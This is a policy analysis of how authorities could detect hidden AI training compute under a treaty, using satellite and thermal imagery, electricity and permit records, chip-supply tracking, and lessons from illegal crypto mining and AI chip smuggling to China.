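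Private groups can also fly over sites where that is legal. In spring 2025, a flyover of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis revealed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permission for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The site was among the best known in the world and nobody was hiding it, but the extra turbines came to light only because somebody hired a plane to look for them.

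Epoch AI sometimes uses heat images from drones to tell whether a data center has started running. Heat images from space were until recently too coarse for this. The Landsat satellites' thermal images have a resolution of 100 meters, so the 2,000-square-meter building that would house 10,000 H100-equivalents would fill about a fifth of one pixel. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters, so the same building would cover about 160 pixels. The Federation expects useful signs of data centers to be visible at that resolution, but it lists testing this as future work. A hot building could also be a foundry or a bakery, so heat images would be most useful for checking a site that already looked suspicious.

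### Electricity records

A utility knows how much power each customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use far more during the day than at night, while a data center's load is high and nearly flat. Epoch AI estimates that the large AI sites in its survey use only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

A utility would easily notice the load from a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the load alone would not prove that the site was doing AI work. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has a load like that of a cold-storage warehouse, a hotel or a telephone exchange. A site with 100 is one of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

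Electricity records work best when combined with images. An ordinary-looking building may have a very unusual electricity bill, and a site with a normal bill for its industry may have cooling equipment that the industry doesn't need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the two kinds of evidence are independent enough that using both would leave far fewer candidates than using either alone.

Consent is the main obstacle, because a foreign government cannot read another country's meter records without spying or the utility's cooperation. A national regulator looking for a private group has a much easier job, since it can ask for the records or get a law passed that requires utilities to report suspicious loads. Internet traffic is less helpful, even to a national regulator, because the enormous amounts of data that chips exchange during training stay inside the building, and traffic through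 the outside connection is modest and irregular.

### Permits, news and other open sources

Developers usually need building, water and air quality permits for a data center, and local governments in the United States often publish them online. The air quality permit, which covers pollution from backup generators, is especially informative. It normally gives the number of generators and the power of each, and the application may include blueprints, the address and the owner. Anyone can read published documents from abroad, but what governments publish varies greatly between countries and even between counties.

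Epoch AI's survey is the best public test of how well open sources can reveal data centers. Its researchers learn of possible sites from company announcements, news stories, social media and earlier databases, then use satellite images and permits to confirm the location and estimate the size. When a report mentioned Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the area, found a large patch of newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for a Meta site.

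The survey covered 15% of the world's AI chips in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Koopmanschap and Barten cite this figure. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the survey covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. It now lists 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 GW for computing equipment, an average of nearly 160 MW each. Part of the increase probably comes from the industry's move to giant sites, which are easier to find.

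Researchers miss a lot when they rely mainly on announcements and web searches. An earlier collection of about 500 AI supercomputers, which Pilz and colleagues compiled this way, covered an estimated 10% to 20% of world capacity in March 2025. It included only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's records, even though those runs produced the world's best-known models and their developers had no treaty to evade.

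Many developers plan sites through holding companies with uninformative names, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, which gives them some protection from detection. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* nevertheless lists more than 500 planned sites in the United States. No one knows how many sites Cleanview missed, and the same is true of every such list. Epoch AI says that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in any source, and that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Three of the four test cases are well below 100 MW, so Cleanview's list is good evidence that outsiders could find the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents but little evidence about the other three.

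Once researchers have found a site, they can estimate its size fairly well. Epoch AI's cooling model gave estimates between 77% and 118% of other figures, where these were available. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. The model first gave an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data center building in Wisconsin because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings are a known exception to the rule that cooling equipment reveals a large site. They have no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of the company's own chips. Epoch AI expects designs like this to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

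Data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also compare suppliers' documents with the list of declared sites. If a cooling company had delivered equipment for 15 MW to an address with no known data center, inspectors would have good reason to visit. They would probably need the suppliers' consent or a government order to get the records.

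None of these methods reveals what the chips are doing. Even for sites it has studied closely, Epoch AI often cannot tell which company uses the computing power. If a developer did forbidden training inside a declared data center, images and electricity records would look normal.

### Sites that someone is trying to hide

All the limits so far assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten regard concealment as the least certain part of their analysis, and there is little public evidence about it because successfully hidden sites would not be publicly known.

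Ordinary images would not show an underground site, although builders would still have to excavate it and operators would still have to remove the heat. Vibration sensors can detect underground pumps, fans and compressors, but only from nearby, so they can help inspectors confirm a suspicion but not search a country. Baker and colleagues also think that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to detect from images.

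A site that generates its own electricity does not appear in a utility's records. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, developers built four such sites in the United States within 18 months, with a combined capacity of 2 GW, so an inspector can no longer treat the lack of a grid connection as suspicious in itself. Power plants of this size are conspicuous, however. Satellite images that Cleanview commissioned show nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two Memphis sites. The generating equipment for 100 or 1,000 H100-equivalents would be much harder to notice.

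The most detailed study of a single hiding place, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), estimates what it would take to run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed and how the site might be detected. Its figures are rough because they rely on engineering calculations and the few small underwater data centers that companies have tried. The site would consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods drawing 150 to 200 MW in total. Satellites would be unlikely to detect heat from the running site except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km, usually inside the host state's territorial waters, and the hum of the transformers would sound much like that of a wind farm or a pumping station.

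Building the site would be far more visible. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables. Analysts can follow these ships by satellite and by the identification signals they broadcast. Few shipyards can make the pods.

Keeping a seabed site running would be harder still. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often have to unplug a connector or clean a fiber by hand to fix faults, and on the seabed this would require repeated visits by ships or many spare parts. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state could make a seabed site work, and that underground sites and disguised industrial buildings are more likely hiding places. They consider the industrial building the easiest to set up,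 because deliveries and staff movements there look ordinary.

The Llama 3 figures also suggest how much routine activity a site on land would generate. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have about five a day, a cluster of 1,000 one every two days, and a cluster of 100 one every three weeks. Many interruptions need no visit, but the larger sites would almost certainly need technicians on hand and regular deliveries of parts. Neighbors and delivery drivers might notice this activity, though a satellite would not.

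### Training spread over many sites

Developers can spread a training run over many small sites, though this makes it less efficient. In 2024 Prime Intellect, a US company, publicly trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the 10^24 at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. The technique is likely to improve for commercial reasons. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to use it more because they may not be able to get enough power in one place.

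Spreading a training run across many sites weakens all the checks described above, since each would have only the power load and cooling of a small site. The main drawback for the team is that it would need more equipment and people. If spreading out cut efficiency by a quarter, a team that needed 10,000 chips in one place would need over 13,000. Every site also needs premises, a power supply and staff to look after the machines, any of whom could talk. With ten sites and a 5% chance of discovery at each, the chance that an authority finds at least one is about 40%, and one site could lead investigators to the rest.

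That calculation assumes the risks are independent. This is reasonable for accidents, such as a landlord getting curious or a technician resigning, but wrong for satellite images, because a method that cannot recognize one small site will probably miss all ten.

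## The record of illegal cryptocurrency mining

Thousands of small groups have mined cryptocurrency, mostly Bitcoin, without the authorities' permission, running power-hungry chips at scattered sites. A mining machine makes trillions of guesses a second at a numerical puzzle, and miners who find an answer earn new coins. Like an AI chip, the machine runs hot day and night. China has banned mining since 2021. Malaysia and Iran allow it under conditions that many miners ignore, usually by stealing electricity or operating without a license. The experience of these countries is evidence of how well authorities find small sites full of chips. However, almost everything known about individual sites comes from those that the authorities caught, and the ones they missed may be quite different.

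### China after the 2021 ban

China had 69.3% of the world's Bitcoin mining in early 2020, according to a University of Cambridge estimate quoted in Fortune (2021). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) uses data from mining pools to track what happened after China's ban. A pool is a group of miners who combine their machines' work and share the earnings, and its operator can tell roughly where each member connects from.

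By this measure China's share fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.29% in September. The centre thought miners were unlikely to have built so many hidden sites in a month, and that many had probably kept mining and disguised their locations until they felt safer. So for two months the best available method showed no mining in China, though there was probably a great deal. The share was 21.11% in January 2022, when the centre's series ends. Its 2024 survey of mining companies, published in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), collected no figures from China.

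Later estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes the method as a weighted blend of pool data, trade in mining machines, and use of the software that runs on them. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports the estimate for late 2025, which put China at 14% of world mining, or 145 exahashes (10^18 guesses) per second, with no breakdown by region. The data firm CryptoQuant put China's share at 15% to 20%, according to Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). Sales by Canaan, a maker of mining machines, are consistent with these estimates. The company earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024.

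*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates that China's miners were producing 115 exahashes per second by the third quarter of 2026, or 12.2% of the world total. Companies in the Cambridge survey used 7.3 GW to produce 268 exahashes per second. At that efficiency, China's miners would draw about 3 GW, and with the newest machines perhaps half as much. Ten to twenty sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each would draw the same amount of power, and China has banned mining for five years. The estimates cover only the national total, so they do not show how large any site was or how long it lasted.

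A December 2025 crackdown in Xinjiang, a remote region of western China, gives some idea of what a determined search can achieve. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, reported industry claims that at least 400,000 machines, totalling 100 exahashes per second, had gone offline. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked the claim against data from individual pools. The steepest falls were in pools that serve North America, where a cold snap had forced miners to cut their power use. Only one large pool stayed down, by about 20 exahashes per second. Philpot's update for the first quarter of 2026 shows China's total falling by the same amount, from 145 to 125. The crackdown therefore seems to have removed about a seventh of China's mining. China's total fell another 8% by the third quarter, but the world total fell 12%, so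 low Bitcoin prices alone could explain that later decline.

Chinese authorities have found mines through unusual electricity use and through internet addresses that connect to mining pools, according to Forkast. But TheEnergyMag believes that officials tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang while operators kept a low profile, and that boasting on social media may have prompted the inspections. Some local governments had built too many data centers and had spare electricity. The national anti-corruption agency also warned that some public servants were using state resources to mine.

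### Malaysia and Thailand

Malaysia has the best official count of illegal mining sites. Its national utility, Tenaga Nasional, identified 13,827 premises that stole electricity for mining between 2020 and August 2025, at a loss of 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), or about $80,000 per site, according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025). If the power was worth 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, an average site took about 800,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 90 kW site for a year or a 50 kW site for nearly two.

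The sites found in individual raids have been small, and at least one was short-lived. In July 2026, police raided four rented properties in the state of Johor, found 71 machines and alleged that the group had been mining for about a month, according to Mugglehead's *Malaysia crypto raid exposes Southeast Asia's growing electricity theft problem*. The average theft is too large for a site of that size to have committed in a month, so many sites must have run for much longer or been much bigger.

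Stolen power usually starts an investigation. Miners who bypass the meter assume that nobody can see their consumption, but the deputy energy minister, Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, pointed out in Protos' *Malaysian minister says crypto miners behind $722M electricity theft* that suppliers can detect unusual use across an area. A utility can compare the power it sends to a neighborhood with the power its meters record there. The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) reports that Tenaga Nasional has also introduced smart-meter monitoring and a database of suspect premises.

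Police then narrow the search on site. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones that fly over rows of shops and abandoned houses to detect unexpected heat, and officers with handheld sensors that pick up irregular power use. Residents also report strange noises. Some miners try to mask the heat and sound, and they move often.

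Nobody knows how many sites the searchers missed. Authorities logged about 3,000 cases in the first nine months of 2025, faster than the average pace of previous years. But Bitcoin was reaching record prices, so there may have been more mines to find. Few cases end in arrest. Police had seized more than 75,000 machines and arrested 629 people since 2022, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026).

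One Malaysian mine attracted attention without any reported theft. It moved into ElementX Mall, a huge and mostly empty shopping complex, in early 2022 and was gone by early 2025, after a TikTok video of it went viral. Mining is legal in Malaysia if operators pay their taxes and electricity bills, so the owners may have had nothing to hide. Even so, the mine ran in a public building for up to three years before it became widely known.

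In Thailand, police seized dozens of machines in abandoned houses near Bangkok and estimated that the stolen electricity was worth about $327,000, according to DW. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, sixty machines of about 3 kW each would take roughly two years to use that much. This is a rough calculation from one raid, but it fits the Malaysian evidence that some illegal mines last for years.

### Iran

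Iranian officials have estimated how many illegal mines they missed, which few other governments have done. *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reports that the state power company, Tavanir, had confiscated over 240,000 illegal machines by February 2025. Those machines drew about 800 MW, and estimates suggested that three times as many were still running, which would mean the authorities had found a quarter of the illegal machines. The head of Tehran province's electricity distributor later gave a lower figure of 427,000 active machines, drawing more than 1,400 MW, according to WANA, an Iranian news agency. CoinGeek reported him as saying that 95% of these were illegal, which would raise the share found to 37%.

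Those shares accumulated over years, so the risk of discovery in any one year was lower. If Tavanir collected its 240,000 machines at an even pace from mid-2019, it collected about 43,000 a year, or 6% to 11% of the illegal machines that officials thought were running. At that rate, a mine would have about a 90% chance of lasting a year.

But the official totals may be far too high. Philpot's figures put Iran at 7 exahashes per second in mid-2025, which would take only about 190 MW at the efficiency of the companies in the Cambridge survey. Older machines would explain part of the gap, as would miners who hide their location from the pools or mine other currencies. Tavanir also had a reason to blame miners for blackouts. If 190 MW were right, Iran would have had about 60,000 machines running, and yearly seizures would have equaled about three-quarters of them. The Iranian record is therefore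 consistent with anything from a small yearly risk of seizure to a very high one.

Informants and neighbors matter more in Iran than in the other cases. Fortune reported in 2021 that the government was using spies to find mining machines in places from homes to mosques. In 2025, residents' complaints about voltage drops across an area led to the discovery of a site there, according to Iran International. Power company staff in Alborz province also stopped a vehicle carrying 26 machines.

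### How large the sites were

CoinDesk (2021) reported that Iran closed 1,620 farms with a combined load of 250 MW in the 18 months to January 2021. The next table compares their average load with loads at smaller groups of sites, including nine that police raided in The Star's *Cops seize 61 bitcoin machines, uncover electricity theft at nine locations* (2025). Where officials counted only machines, the table uses 3 kW per machine, because those seized in Iran drew 2.3 to 3.3 kW. The last column shows how many H100-equivalents the same power would run at 1.5 kW each.

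| Sites | Number | Average power | H100-equivalents at that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal farms, Iran, 2019–2021 | 1,620 | 154 kW | about 100 |
| Illegal farms, Tehran province | 104 | 32 kW | about 20 |
| Illegal farms, Alborz province, 2025 | 26 | about 20 kW | about 13 |
| Raided premises, Manjung, Malaysia, 2025 | 9 | about 20 kW | about 13 |
| Raided premises, Johor, Malaysia, 2026 | 4 | about 50 kW | about 35 |
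| Licensed centers, Iran, 2021 | 50 | 4.2 MW | about 2,800 |

The record of illegal mining is mainly relevant to the project with 100 H100-equivalents, but also to clusters near the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty, which would draw about 24 kW. Police and utilities have found thousands of sites of this size, though satellites would probably miss them.

The record shows much less about 1,000 H100-equivalents. The legal centers in Iran were on average 27 times the size of the illegal farms that the authorities closed. Illegal operators may have avoided building large sites because they expected to be caught, or large sites may have had protectors and stayed open, and the averages cannot distinguish these explanations. The record contains no well-documented illegal site at the two largest sizes. China's 1.5 to 3 GW of hidden mining shows only that many unrelated operators can keep a large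 total running.

### Differences between mining and training

The offense in Malaysia is usually stealing electricity. All 13,827 premises in the official count were stealing it, so the count excludes miners who paid. A hidden AI project that paid for its power would not cause the utility losses that start most Malaysian cases. China is the closer comparison because mining is illegal there even for operators who pay. Chinese power companies gain from selling to miners, and a large share of the country's mining has survived.

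Miners can also manage with poor connections and frequent stops. Each machine needs very little data from the pool and works without the others, so an operator can put seven machines in one house and seven in the next. A training run is much harder to split up. A mine can also shut down instantly and restart later. According to TheEnergyMag, it is plausible that some Xinjiang miners sat out the inspections this way. A training run can resume from a saved copy, but every idle week gives the authorities more time to find it. These differences make secret AI projects easier to detect than illegal mines.

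On the other hand, miners have to stay in contact with a pool or the wider Bitcoin network to get paid. Chinese authorities traced some miners through that contact, and outsiders can estimate the size of the hidden industry only because of it. A cluster training a model in one building doesn't need such contact. If hidden AI projects existed, nobody could use a public record to work out how many there were and compare that with the number found.

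Illegal mining earns money immediately. An operator whose machines are seized after a few months may already have made a profit, so many people accept a high risk of being caught. Competitors copy them, which gives police thousands of cases to learn from. Few groups would attempt a hidden AI project, which earns nothing until it has a working model. Searchers would therefore have far less practice, and most of the suspicious sites they checked would be false alarms.

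Mining hardware is also easier to get than AI hardware. The Cambridge centre attributes mining's popularity partly to its upfront cost being lower than that of high-performance computing, the business closest to AI. Canaan told Reuters that China allows companies to make and sell mining machines but not to mine with them. The best AI chips cost far more and come from few suppliers, and the United States restricts their export. Smugglers get around those restrictions, but a hidden AI project still has fewer places to buy hardware than a miner does. Canaan's sales figures suggest that supplier records can be useful, since they showed mining recovering in China when no one could map the mines.

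Whether illegal miners survive also depends on how much anyone wants to stop them. Malaysia set up a joint committee of its finance ministry, central bank and utility only in November 2025, after five years of thefts. Mining in Venezuela kept growing after the government reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026 because, according to an analyst Philpot quotes, the state runs most of it. A government that believed a hidden AI project could kill large numbers of people would search harder than any of these governments searched for miners. That would not help if the government were running or protecting the project.

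## Checking chip purchases, and the record of smuggling

A hidden project needs chips before it needs electricity or a building, and almost all advanced AI chips are sold through a few companies. An authority that could read those companies' records might notice a large purchase months before satellites could photograph anything. Chip smuggling into China is the best available test of whether such checks would work. The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Many people have evaded the restrictions, and prosecutors and reporters have described some of the cases in detail.

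### A short list of suppliers

Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins an AI processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that lets these chips receive data fast enough. ASML alone makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits.

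Every AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so inspectors could check the records for each against the others. A company that understated its output would have memory deliveries it could not explain. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that authorities track each new chip from the factory to the data center that will use it, and halt production at any factory they cannot track. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. If tracking worked, a hidden project would have to rely on chips made before tracking began.

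China is the main gap in checking chip purchases. Huawei has its own AI chips, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and foreign inspectors could read SMIC's records only with Beijing's consent. For a long time this gap mattered little for training. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known. Only two were trained on Chinese chips. Chinese hardware has spread since then. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's "DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips" (December 2026).

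### Chips with a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them, but at the time had located the buildings for only 15%. Owners are much easier to identify than sites because sellers have records of their sales.

Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including smaller companies it can name and owners it cannot identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

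The limit is very loose. Counting each chip as one H100, a million chips could equip ten projects with 100,000 H100-equivalents each, or 10,000 projects with 100 each. The limit could also be too low, because sales records would still list a known company as the buyer if it had secretly passed its chips on.

The number of innocent owners is a bigger problem for an inspector. If the 3.36 million chips with other owners were all in clusters of 10,000, there would be 336 clusters to check, and a well-staffed inspectorate could visit every one. Clusters of 1,000 would require 3,360 visits and clusters of 100 would require 33,600, and almost all of those visits would be false alarms.

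### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power to China by the end of 2025, with 90% confidence. The median is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate is based on two separate calculations.

In one estimate of chip smuggling to China, Epoch AI added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, mostly from indictments and newspaper investigations, and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and reporters had found about 25% of the trade. The estimate depends most on this assumption. If 100,000 chips from the public cases reached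 China, a detection rate of 25% implies a total of 400,000, a rate of 10% implies a million, and a rate of 80% implies 125,000. Epoch AI considered that whole range plausible. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other calculation starts with the sellers in China, where trading in these chips is legal and dealers advertise openly. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found between 70 and 100 distributors. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a range for how many chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000). Near the middle of those ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year, but a few very large sellers raise the estimate considerably. Epoch AI also added an allowance for buyers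 who bypass the dealers, and its median estimate was about 700,000.

The nearly 300,000 documented H100-equivalents are about 45% of the combined estimate's median and about 19% of its upper bound. If the true total is at the lower bound, almost all of the smuggled chips have been documented. But these shares overstate how much smuggling is detected, because they treat every allegation as true and every diverted chip as delivered. Epoch AI's first calculation, with a median of 530,000 and a detection rate of 25%, implies that only about 130,000 of the documented chips reached China.

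Epoch AI's 25% detection rate is itself a judgment, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The smuggling record therefore can't be used to measure how good detection is without an outside assumption. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Both are close to Epoch AI's figures, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed much of its seller calculation from CNAS.

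Customs data is a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, but a sixfold difference in one product is hard to explain that way. The comparison costs almost nothing and needs no informant, but it doesn't identify the buyers, sellers or sites.

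The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis has a higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported in December that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At 1.5 kW per chip, that is a million H100-equivalents, within Epoch AI's range but well above its median.

### How large the known cases were

Epoch AI's list of diversion cases can be sorted by the same four sizes used for hidden projects.

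| H100-equivalents in the case | Alleged operations | Combined H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2 | about 20 |
| 100 to 999 | 1 | about 130 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 6 | about 18,000 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 1 | about 10,000 |
| 100,000 or more | 2 | about 252,000 |

Two operations account for almost 90% of the total, but reporting from China suggests that smuggling is less concentrated than that. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and many sellers described moving dozens of chips a month. Orders of that size must be common, yet the list contains only one operation between 100 and 999 H100-equivalents. Small operations evidently escape notice much more often than large ones.

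The table gives the size of each smuggling operation, which may have served many customers. A hidden project that bought 200 chips from a very large smuggler might be discovered when that smuggler was caught, even though its own order was small.

### Three cases

The largest case involves servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. In a March 2026 announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert...*, Department of Justice prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, more than the largest of the four hidden projects would need. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, or nearly 29,000 H100-equivalents at the same conversion rate.

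The manufacturer's compliance staff noticed something wrong as the buyer's orders grew, and they held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that insiders got the holds lifted, and that the group misled the company's auditors and a Commerce Department inspector about where the servers were. The group could not easily hide that the buyer had too little data-center capacity to use what it was buying, so anyone who compared its orders with its capacity had reason to be suspicious.

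Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

Comparing imports with installed chips also raised suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. A December 2025 Bloomberg investigation, cited by Epoch AI, found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. Chips in storage or in transit could explain part of the gap, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The United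 States blacklisted it in late November 2026 over the risk of diversion.

Loan documents led to the discovery of a rack of Nvidia chips in Shanghai that same month. *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, reports that a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered hardware as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The documents, which reached Chinese regulators in November, included the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It has never been legal to ship Blackwell chips to China without an American license. Another company had described a Blackwell server at the same data center when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

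Bloomberg published its findings on Friday, 27 November. By Monday, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, which had assembled the rack, had traced the serial number to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Reuters (AsiaOne, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026). But the news agency AFP reported that Gigabyte was still investigating whether it was the same rack (Deccan Chronicle, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China*, 2026).

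Reporters looked at this data center because of its links to Alice Huang, a businesswoman who formerly controlled Megaspeed and whom the US government suspects of spying for China. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia had opened an investigation earlier in November into its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), over an affair with her. Without that scandal, the serial number might have gone unnoticed. Reuters then found up to $270 million worth of AI equipment in Chinese central bank records of loans to companies linked to Alice Huang. The borrowers had listed much of it as located at the same site.

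This one rack is larger than the smallest hidden project. Epoch AI's conversions imply that a Blackwell chip equals about two and a half H100s, so the rack's 72 chips equal roughly 180. Loan records can therefore expose a very small amount of hardware, but only if the owner borrows against it, which a project with a rich backer would have no reason to do.

### How long discovery took

The Shanghai rack came to light about a year after it left Gigabyte. At 40% of peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, twice the threshold at which the MIRI draft treaty bans training.

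In the Super Micro case, the alleged scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors announced the charges 29 months later, in March 2026. That was about ten months after servers went to China in April and May 2025. In those ten months, a group that had set up 10,000 H100-equivalents from those shipments could have finished a training run of 10^26 FLOP, though probably not the experiments a developer needs to do first.

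The Department of Commerce inspected the buyer's warehouse in December 2025, and Epoch AI notes that the department had put a hold on shipments to this buyer long before the indictment. The Department of Justice's announcement did not say what first prompted the investigation. The scheme therefore ran unsuspected for at most 29 months, and possibly for much less.

The smuggling record also makes detection look faster than it was. Epoch AI assumes a fairly high detection rate partly because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can uncover all of that smuggler's earlier shipments. Those shipments count as detected even though the chips reached their users long before. A hidden project might buy its chips only once, so investigators would have fewer chances to catch it and no other purchases to lead them to it.

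### What the sellers knew

For years Nvidia denied that smuggling was a problem. Grunewald, citing a May 2025 Bloomberg story, writes that Jensen Huang insisted there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. Prosecutors say the $510 million in shipments was ending that same month. Huang also once claimed that Blackwell racks were too big to smuggle. The Blackwell rack in Shanghai is about the size of a very large refrigerator, and racks of its type can weigh more than 1,500 kg.

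But on 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News ("3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony", December 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek ("Jensen Huang hearing", December 2026).

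Sellers hold the most useful records for detecting smuggling but have little commercial reason to search them. Gigabyte asks its customers for written assurances that they will not pass servers on, and it traced a serial number within a weekend after someone else had published it. A broker told reporters that an order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger a site visit by Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. The visit apparently did not stop the diversion, since Epoch AI includes the order among its diversion cases and leaves out attempts known to have failed.

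The government also had few people looking for smuggled chips. In 2025 CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Department of Commerce that polices exports, had an annual enforcement budget of $55 million. The smuggling record therefore probably understates what a determined search of sales records could find.

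### Where the comparison breaks down

Smugglers hid chips from export officials, but many of the AI developers who used the chips operated openly. They had company names, customers and bank loans, and some released their models to the public. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of restricted chips in the models themselves. Chinese law did not forbid the trade, so dealers could advertise and reporters could telephone them. A hidden project would avoid most of this exposure. But if its host government opposed it, it would have no open market to buy from, and a seller could report it to that government as well as to foreign ones.

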